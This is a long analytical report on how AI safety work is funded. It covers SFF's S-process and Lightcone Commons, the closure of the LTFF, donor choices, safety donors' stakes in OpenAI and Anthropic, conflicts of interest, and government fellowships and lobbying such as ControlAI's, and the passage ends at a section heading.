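The funder trusts Ana slightly more than Ben, and values the blocks she directs at 10, 8 and 6 and the blocks he directs at 9, 7 and 5. The program then allocates the money as follows.

| Block | Who directs it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana (10, against 9 for Ben) | Laboratory (10) |
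| 2 | Ben (9, against 8 for Ana) | Training course (9) |
| 3 | Ana (8, against 7 for Ben) | Policy group (7, against 6 for a second block to the laboratory) |
| 4 | Ben (7, against 6 for Ana) | Laboratory (5, against 4 for a second block to the course) |
| 5 | Ana (6, against 5 for Ben) | Policy group (3, against 2 for a third block to the laboratory) |

The laboratory and the policy group each receive $200,000, and the course receives $100,000. The policy group gets this much even though Ben thinks it is worthless, because an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator under the S-process. If the program had averaged the two sets of scores, the policy group would have received $100,000 and the course $200,000.

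This favours unusual projects that a committee would reject, but it gives a sceptic little power. If Ben thought the policy group would do serious harm, he could only score it at zero and try to persuade Ana or the funder. One mistaken enthusiast can therefore get a harmful project funded. This matters more in AI policy than in, say, basic research, because a badly judged campaign can damage other groups' work.

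Evaluators can also gain by hiding their views. Suppose Ben scores the laboratory at zero, expecting Ana to pay for it. His second block then goes to the course, and Ana's third goes to the laboratory, which she now values more than a second block for the policy group. The laboratory still gets $200,000, the course gains $100,000, and the policy group that Ben dislikes loses $100,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated for SFF four times, accepts that such tricks exist but argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the other participants would easily notice them. That is likely when evaluators have to explain their scores, but less likely when they have 200 applications to discuss.

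In SFF's real rounds, separate panels of evaluators, called tracks, work in parallel. The main track has six evaluators. The freedom track, focused on concentrations of power, and the fairness track, focused on people who lack power, have three each. SFF also adds a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves, which restores some of the influence of broad agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $3.58 million of that year's $34.33 million to this average.

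The same announcement shows how much one panel can matter. The freedom track supplied all but $46,000 of the about $1.6 million recommended for MIRI. This doesn't prove that the main track's evaluators thought little of MIRI, since the value their curves assigned to further funding would also have fallen once another track had paid.

### Speculation grants and Lightcone Commons

An S-process round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a project about to run out of money. SFF therefore gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each and lets them approve grants on their own. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

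A speculation grant also guarantees a place in the next round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so an applicant usually has to convince a speculator before any evaluator considers the application. SFF counts the speculation grant towards the amount the evaluators later recommend. If they recommend less than the grant, the applicant keeps the whole grant. In 2025, CAIS had a speculation grant of $433,911 and a later recommendation of $289,000, so it kept about $145,000 more than the evaluators recommended.

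Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, launched a variant of it in July 2026 that is open to many more funders. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains that each evaluator ranks projects by which should receive money first, and each funder can rank evaluators, projects or both. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $1 million wants a project to have $100,000, and a funder with $3 million wants it to have $150,000. The smaller funder pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the larger funder pays $75,000. The larger funder also pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

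Lightcone Commons drops several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a speculation grant, and evaluators can ignore fields they know little about. Funders can appoint direct grantors, who work much like speculators. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round refills the grantor's budget. No evaluator or funder can veto another's grant, so one mistaken enthusiast can still get a project funded.

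Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with reductions for large sums. The platform keeps 3% and the evaluators get 2%, so an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This pays capable people for work that can take 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. But evaluators earn more when funders entrust them with more money, and they can win that trust with persuasive arguments before anyone knows whether the grants worked.

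### What went wrong in 2026

SFF closed applications for its main round on 22 April 2026 and announced the results on 30 September. Evaluators received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 a year earlier, and the volume strained the process. SFF had told them to expect 30 hours of work, but *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by one of the evaluators, describes a much heavier workload, faulty software and applications so long that the writer probably read none in full. Some evaluators drew curves that did not match their views. One evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after a colleague objected.

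An SFF staff member replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide the rest among themselves. But Mowshowitz, who already knew many of the applicants, agreed with the criticisms and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Neither evaluator considered the round a waste. *SFF is very suboptimal* guessed that the round's grants would achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

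The round's other problem was uncertainty about which recommendations SFF would carry out. Its administrators did not want to support work that might inflame public debate about AI, and they tried to exclude many advocacy projects. Evaluators therefore spent time on applications that had little chance of being funded, and SFF did not carry out some of their recommendations, as the administrators later acknowledged.

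SFF also asked nine outside organisations for their views on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to Manifund, SFF's administrators later said that the panel had only ever been advisory, and that their earlier messages had wrongly suggested it could approve or veto grants. SFF has named four of the nine members, and three of those, CAIS, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received SFF funding recommendations in 2025. A panel like this can give some weight to objections that the S-process ignores. But its members may compete for money with the groups they judge, so SFF should publish all their names and say when they recuse themselves.

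Applicants also had a poor idea of how much money was available. SFF had estimated $14 million to $28 million for the round but recommended $63.13 million. It had estimated $2 million to $4 million for the freedom track, which ended with $31.22 million. Since the announcement, SFF has lowered the round's total by about $1.4 million and publicly withdrawn one grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund failed more gradually. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, mostly to individuals and small projects. Its managers stepped back in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), they say they chose to close the fund because donors had trusted them to use the money as intended. They also blame friction with their host organisation over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Of the roughly $3.7 million left,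 about $2.8 million is for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest helped start the Transformative AI Fund.

Donors could have seen signs of trouble earlier. The fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its last detailed report covered grants up to March 2024. Its successor has a similar purpose but new management, so the old fund's record is weak evidence of how well the new one will choose grants. Giving What We Can, which assesses charities and grantmakers for donors, therefore declines in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* to apply its favourable evaluation of the old fund to the new one. It had approached eight grantmakers in this field and hoped to complete several evaluations in 2026, but fell short of that goal.

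Small donors are losing a second option because Longview is closing its public Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $700 each.

Several intermediaries have also left their grant lists incomplete or unpublished. In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but it had published no list by November. Lightcone Commons expected its first round to distribute about $45 million. It had announced no results by 1 November, though at least one recipient had reported its own grant. Coefficient had announced a $160 million grant to Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, but neither appeared in its public database.

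Some of these gaps are ordinary delays, and secrecy can protect grantees doing sensitive work. But missing lists make displacement harder to estimate. A donor who can't see that a group has just won a large grant may give it money it no longer needs.

### Whether grantmakers are the bottleneck

Many funders believe the field needs people to choose grants more than it needs money. Coefficient's figures support this. If its 43 AI grantmaking staff commit $1 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for about $23 million, or roughly $2 million a month. When Coefficient can't fill a grantmaking job, money it is willing to give may go unspent for a year.

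Elsewhere, evaluators have approved more projects than they could pay for. A round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the $1 million available went to only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Mowshowitz would have been happy for his SFF choices to receive far more than the round could offer. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists more grants that SFF's evaluators would make if they had more money.

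These observations are compatible because some grants need more work than others. Evaluators can approve a familiar group's next budget fairly quickly, but starting an organisation means finding a gap, recruiting a founder and helping with the first plans. Coefficient wants to help start more organisations, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a search for founders that offers funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A shortage of grantmakers is probably the main constraint on new organisations and very large grants, while small projects that somebody has already checked often lack only money.

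A funder short of staff can hire more people or spend less time on each grant, and Coefficient has done both. The $10 million grant it approved 12 days after the first conversation will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Tsimerman's mathematical ability needed little checking, but it is harder to judge in 12 days whether he can run an institute and whether the mathematicians who join it will do useful safety research. The grant is called "initial", which may limit the risk if Coefficient makes later money depend on early results.

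At the research-years model's discount of 20% a year, a month's delay reduces a grant's value by about 1.8%. As a rough guide, an extra month of checking would then be worthwhile if it had more than about a 2% chance of stopping a useless grant. But this ignores the other grants the grantmaker could have worked on in that month. If a month of full-time checks on a $10 million grant prevented $2 million of equally good grants elsewhere, the chance would have to be above 20%. Quick approval therefore makes sense for most grants at a funder as short of staff as Coefficient, but a second opinion that takes a colleague one day is still worthwhile for a $10 million grant.

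When Coefficient Giving announced the changes, it explained that it had removed steps especially for grants that were clearly good enough. The danger is that a grant can look clearly good because the investigator and the approver share assumptions. Coefficient could test this by sending a random sample of its fast approvals to an outside reviewer and publishing how often the reviewer disagreed.

### What a donor should choose

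A person with $5,000 should not spend weeks deciding where to give it. Habryka recommends that funders who choose projects themselves spend 50 hours, and even that would be one hour for every $100 given. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* generally favours pooled funds with specialist grantmakers, but the obvious choice, the Transformative AI Fund, has not yet published any grants. For now, a better default is a Manifund regrantor whose past grants and reasoning the donor finds convincing. The new fund may become a good alternative after its first quarterly report, which it has promised by the end of 2026.

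A small gift can also unlock money from SFF's matching pledges. In 2025, SFF recommended about $9.7 million that recipients could collect only if other donors also gave. With a one-to-one pledge, a $5,000 gift releases another $5,000. That extra money is a gain only if the recipient would not have collected it anyway, so the donor should ask how much of the pledge remains and when it expires.

A donor with $500,000 can get more help, either from Coefficient, which works with people who give more than $250,000 a year, or through Longview's private funds. Either suits a donor who broadly shares the adviser's view of the problem and has little time. A donor who doubts that view, or doesn't yet know whom to trust, would learn more from Lightcone Commons, where evaluators disagree openly. The fee would be $25,000, and Habryka suggests about 10 hours of reading for a funder who doesn't already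 trust one of the evaluators. Since the platform has published no results, the donor could start with $100,000 in one round and commit the rest after seeing which projects that round funded.

A donor with $50 million could hire staff instead of using Lightcone Commons, whose standard fee on that sum would be $2.5 million, enough to employ several grantmakers for years, although large funders pay less. But good grantmakers are scarce, and a new foundation may take years to work well. Mowshowitz warns that new large donors tend to favour safe, familiar charities, be taken in by manipulative people, or leave much of their money unspent. He recommends Lightcone Commons as a remedy and earns fees from it, but the risks he describes are real.

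Moskovitz's giving suggests a sensible compromise. Besides giving through Coefficient, he funds $29.03 million of the grants from SFF's 2026 main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. A new donor could likewise take advice from Longview or Coefficient, let several independent evaluators allocate part of the budget, and hire a small staff over time. A donor of this size also has the bargaining power to make an intermediary publish every grant and its expected result.

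## Money between safety donors and AI companies

Some large donors have put money into frontier developers, hoping to make them safer from the inside. Those companies have since become so valuable that their shares could soon pay for much of the work on AI safety, which gives people in the field a financial reason to want the companies to prosper.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years and gave Open Philanthropy no equity. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement after OpenAI asked about money for safety research.

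Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) argues that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy therefore expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from what the money paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its advisers, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

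Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI more than it had given in all its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, its gain from the grant was the public support of a leading safety funder.

Outsiders still can't tell what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, but the answer has stayed largely private. Defenders of the grant say it led to improvements that they can't describe because of confidentiality. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

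In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board, as did Tasha McCauley, another director who had dismissed him.

This is only indirect evidence about the 2017 grant, which had run out by then, and Toner did not represent Open Philanthropy. But it showed how quickly a board seat can lose its power. In 2017 OpenAI relied on donations, so a large donor had some leverage. By 2023 it depended on Microsoft's money and computers and on staff with valuable equity, and Microsoft and the staff together could reverse a decision that the directors had the legal right to make. The partnership also did not produce lasting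 agreement about regulation, since OpenAI's president is now a major backer of Leading the Future.

### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn had long backed AI companies because he thought the technology was dangerous, and he had been an early investor in DeepMind and one of its directors before Google bought it. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he explained in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. On this view, the more shares worried investors hold, the fewer purely commercial investors can use to demand faster growth.

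Tallinn liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but from the start he feared that another competitor would speed up AI development, which he called "proliferation". He declined a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, who served until 2024.

In spring 2023 Tallinn concluded that "Plan A failed", after Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer, and credited it with holding back a chatbot it could have released much earlier. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

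The investment looks better as a way of raising money. Tallinn's policy has roughly been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he is funding $34.10 million of the grants from SFF's 2026 main round. The weakness of this plan is that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so much of the money may become available too late if AI advances very quickly.

### Whether donors sped up the race

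Critics, many of them in the AI safety community, argue that these donors helped to start or speed up the race they feared. The money let OpenAI and Anthropic hire people and buy computing power. The donors' approval may have mattered more, because it reassured talented people who would otherwise have hesitated to work on powerful AI. Once another strong lab existed, its rivals had to move faster to stay ahead.

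The financial part of this charge is fairly weak for OpenAI. OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received about $130 million in donations in total, so Open Philanthropy's grant made up nearly a quarter. The grant roughly equaled what OpenAI spent in 2017 alone. Without it, OpenAI might have had to slow down, or other donors might have given more. OpenAI might also have turned to commercial investors before 2019, when it created its for-profit arm, and in that case the grant slightly delayed the commercial race.

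Anthropic depended more on people close to the safety community. Tallinn led its first funding round. Its second, in 2022, raised $580 million, including about $500 million from FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then effective altruism's best-known donor. FTX supplied about 70% of the money from the two rounds, but the shares it received carried no votes.

The donors' defenders reply that the companies would have existed anyway, with less concern for safety. Investors were willing to back well-known AI researchers before ChatGPT appeared. In spring 2022, the new companies Adept and Inflection raised $65 million and $225 million. Anthropic's founders had led some of OpenAI's most important work and could probably have found other investors for Tallinn's round, though replacing FTX's $500 million would have been harder.

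This reply weakens the case for investing as well as the case against it. If f in the displacement formula is close to 1, the donor's money did little to speed up the company, but a company that can easily replace an investor has little reason to do what that investor wants. The second half of the reply, that other backers would have meant less concern for safety, needs separate evidence. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they chose their investors, and might have run the company much the same way with ordinary venture capital.

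Several kinds of record would help to settle the dispute:

- **Rejected offers.** If other investors offered Anthropic similar sums in 2021 and 2022, the safety donors' money made little difference to its speed.
- **Early recruits' accounts.** If many joined because safety funders had vouched for the company, the donors' approval did speed it up.
- **Rivals' plans.** Internal documents could show whether Google or OpenAI brought forward releases because of Anthropic.
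- **Board minutes.** These could show whether a director with ties to safety donors ever changed a decision.

Some of this may still become public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already released many of the company's early emails. For now, the charge is more plausible for the approval donors gave these companies, and for FTX's investment, than for the 2017 grant or Tallinn's round.

### What company wealth might pay for

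Money from the companies' success could soon dwarf what safety donors put in. The table values Anthropic's shares at the offer price of $83.

| Source | Approximate value | Who decides where it goes | Share promised to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The Foundation's board | No fixed share, but one of its three programmes covers AI risks |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | None |
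| Anthropic staff pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | Mainly individual employees | None |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Each founder | None |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that kept control of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of those holdings. Its giving has since grown quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that it approved $1 billion in donations over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million.

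Only part of this concerns AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation also funds medical research and community groups, and its AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named all 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million, including arts groups and local newsrooms. By November, the foundation still had not publicly named the recipients of its AI resilience grants. It also has no application process for AI safety work, as Manifund notes, so researchers have to wait for its staff to find them.

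Companies also pay into research funds, on a much smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with Tallinn and several foundations, and it raised just over $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. When Meridian announced its closure in 2025, the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The announcement also lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 projects, including one by Apollo Research to detect AI agents that scheme against their users. The fund named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

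Some newer offers are in kind or carry conditions that suit the donor. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years, though providing it may cost Nvidia much less. Mercor, which supplies experts and data for training AI models, has committed $5 million to safety research but excludes startups that sell AI training data. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is designed to be more independent, with a government body running a pool of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others contribute.

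Anthropic's listing could bring in far more. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it can make charitable grants or give in other ways, such as payments to workers who lose out from AI. Anthropic has published no timetable for spending the money.

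Employees may give sooner. About half take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches each share they pledge with three more if they are longer-serving, or one more if they are newer. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged $23 billion and will draw $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share. Once employees can transfer their shares, they may put them into donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to working charities.

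The seven founders must wait longer, up to a year from the offering for most of their shares. Their pledge names no causes or dates, and they would lose little control by fulfilling it. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that each keeps a say in how to cast them while holding as little as 2% of their original shares. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

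Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If a tenth of the staff pledges and matching shares did, that would be $6.6 billion, more than six times what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Shares in a single frontier developer would then be the field's largest source of money.

### Conflicts of interest

Anyone whose wealth depends on an AI company has a reason to oppose measures that would reduce the company's value, such as a long pause or strict liability for harm. Pledging the shares to charity doesn't fully remove that reason. If an employee has pledged $10 million of shares and the company adds $30 million more in shares, the employee's chosen charities lose $4 million when a law cuts the share price by a tenth. An employee who cares about those charities may dislike the law even with no personal money at stake.

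Recipients face a similar pressure. A policy group that hopes for money from Anthropic's staff may soften its criticism of Anthropic without anyone asking it to. But financial interest doesn't determine what people do. Tallinn invested in Anthropic and still funds work on speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could lower the value of Anthropic's shares.

As Coefficient began to invest in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity, it adopted a rule that, by default, it and Good Ventures keep no stake in these companies and donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. Manifund reports that Coefficient wants its policy funding to be independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

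AMF is a sensible choice because it has no role in AI policy, but Coefficient already funds it, and announced $212 million for it in August (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If AMF sold donated shares for $50 million and Coefficient then gave it $40 million less than planned, Coefficient would in effect have kept 80% of the shares' value. Coefficient could address this problem by publishing what it would have given AMF without the shares, or by choosing a charity that it doesn't otherwise fund. The rule is also only a default, so outsiders need to know when Coefficient makes an exception.

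Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their older stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who controls the shares or whether the proceeds will pay for AI policy work. Rules about equity also don't cover personal ties, such as Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025 after leaving Open Philanthropy.

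Astralis, the pooled fund that works mainly in Asia and Europe, has a stricter rule about who can donate. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. This lets it fund criticism of any developer without risking the loss of a donor, but it also excludes what may become the largest source of new safety money. Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention former employees, outside investors or people who own AI shares, any of whom could have as much at stake as a current employee.

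Neither rule covers the organisations that finally spend the money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF and the company-backed AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. Google helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, and FAR.AI tests Google's models. This connection has not stopped FAR.AI from publicising an embarrassing result about Gemini. The announcement gives only a combined total for all its funders. If FAR.AI published how much each one gave, readers of its tests could judge how much money it would lose by offending a company.

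## Supplying expertise to government and lobbying lawmakers

A donor with shares in a frontier developer can influence that one company at most, while a government can set rules that bind all frontier developers. Donors try to influence governments by paying for policy research, experts who work inside government offices, and advocates who meet lawmakers to make specific requests.

### Policy research and the case of CSET

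Policy research gives officials usable evidence before they have to decide. A think tank picks a question that a government will probably face, publishes an analysis and briefs the staff who handle the subject. When events force a decision, those staff turn to existing work. Researchers may also take government jobs and bring their analysis with them.

In an early, large effort to supply expertise to government, Open Philanthropy helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million over five years. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research funding body, and Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, was among its first staff. CSET researchers mapped the supply chain for advanced computer chips and found that China depended on manufacturing tools from the United States and a few allies.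 Matheny had worked in the White House by October 2022, when the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

This sequence of events doesn't show that CSET caused the controls. The government had already restricted chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020, so officials were moving in this direction anyway. CSET more plausibly helped them choose which chips and tools to restrict. Matheny went on to lead RAND, a much larger think tank. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming White House action. The head of a think tank has a reason to claim credit, so accounts from the officials who wrote the rules would be better evidence.

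Experiments show that research can change decisions when the policy is simple. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues told officials in randomly chosen Brazilian municipalities about evidence that reminder letters increase tax payments. Those municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters are cheap and nobody lobbies against them, which is rarely true of rules for AI companies.

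An experiment in the US Congress tested an approach closer to what CSET does. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott, Long and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices and connected half of them with researchers on child and family policy. The connected offices introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence than the other offices did, though most bills introduced in Congress never become law. Some of the people who ran the trial had also developed the programme it tested.

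### Fellows in government offices

A fellowship supplies a person instead of a report. A nonprofit recruits someone with technical knowledge, trains them in how policy works, helps them find a host office and pays their salary. The host directs the fellow's work and may later offer a permanent job.

Hall and Deardorff (2006) explain in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* how free labour can affect what lawmakers do without changing their minds. Lawmakers have more goals than their staff have time for, so outside help lets them pursue more of the goals they already hold. A senator who vaguely worries about AI may do nothing until someone in the office can draft a bill.

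TechCongress, which began in 2015, places technologists with members and committees of Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people more widely in Washington, including at federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon said in a job advertisement on Mediabistro that it had placed more than 100 experts in its first three years or so. Under its published terms for 2026, fellows get one to two years of funding.

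A fellow is fairly cheap for this field. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Each also receives $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. A mid-level fellow costs $150,000 a year, excluding recruitment, training and any moving expenses. A donor with $1 million could pay for between six and seven years of a mid-level fellow's work.

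If half of the fellows would have found policy jobs without Horizon, each extra year of expertise costs $300,000. Horizon could estimate this share by checking how many of its rejected finalists entered government anyway.

### Politico's criticism and what has changed

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and influential think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had moved directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system for AI.

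The critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement was legal. According to Lazzaro, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

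Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. This addresses the cruder charge that a donor was giving orders to congressional staff, but not the concern about who applies. People who seek an AI fellowship probably worry about AI more than the average congressional aide does, and a busy office may rely on whoever understands the subject. Still, a source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows' views vary widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic claims and heavy regulation.

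Critics also need evidence that fellows changed what their offices did. The Examiner's best example is Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Banks might have wanted such a bill anyway, and might have asked for a fellow because he already cared about chips. A fairer test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

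Since 2023 the fellowships have spread across both parties. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found others at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Horizon has also added other routes into policy work. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertises an event, run jointly with the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, that drew 42 participants in its previous edition. A part-time programme that began in April 2025 offers career grants of up to $100,000 and had approved 15 by early 2026, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

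Other organisations now supply experts too. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows who work on biosecurity and on how government evaluates AI models. With more providers, no single donor's network can supply all the experts on AI, although several providers may share a donor.

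Horizon's finances are the least settled part of the dispute. It says its donors span the political spectrum, but the Examiner traced $2.9 million of its startup money to Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 to Good Ventures, both funded by Moskovitz and Tuna. At $150,000 per fellow per year, the Good Ventures money alone would pay about 79 fellows for a year. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by publishing each large donor's share of its budget.

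The attack has also changed political direction. In 2023, critics thought that talk of catastrophe would help technology companies escape regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". A fellow with a known link to the movement may now find it harder to work in an administration that treats it as an enemy, whatever that fellow believes.

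### ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, asks lawmakers for public commitments. Its staff write to politicians they have never met, meet with those who agree, and brief them on the risk of human extinction. The staff then ask the politicians to sign a statement, and later to speak publicly or support legislation. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices.

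The UK campaign is the most advanced. It began in December 2024 and had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These figures come from a 2026 evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, which found that 48.5% of the previously uncommitted politicians who agreed to a meeting signed afterwards. These politicians were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the email.

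ControlAI did this with 9 to 15 full-time staff over the period, about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament. Andrea describes its budget as small compared to the scale of the problem. As a rough guide, if each employee costs $150,000 a year, three people for 16 months cost $600,000, or $4,800 per signature. Counting a total staff of 12 raises the figure to $19,200, although many of them worked on the media, the public or other countries.

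ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits the outreach with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Meetings with lawmakers have been harder to get in Washington. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress, while a single employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers. The American team met roughly one-seventh as many lawmakers per employee, though it also briefed staff in many offices whose members it did not meet.

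The UK statement commits its signatories to much less than ControlAI's own goal of a ban. It notes that scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and it describes superintelligent AI as a danger to national and global security. Its only request is that the government deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The governing Labour Party made that promise before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

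### The comparison with eight other campaigns

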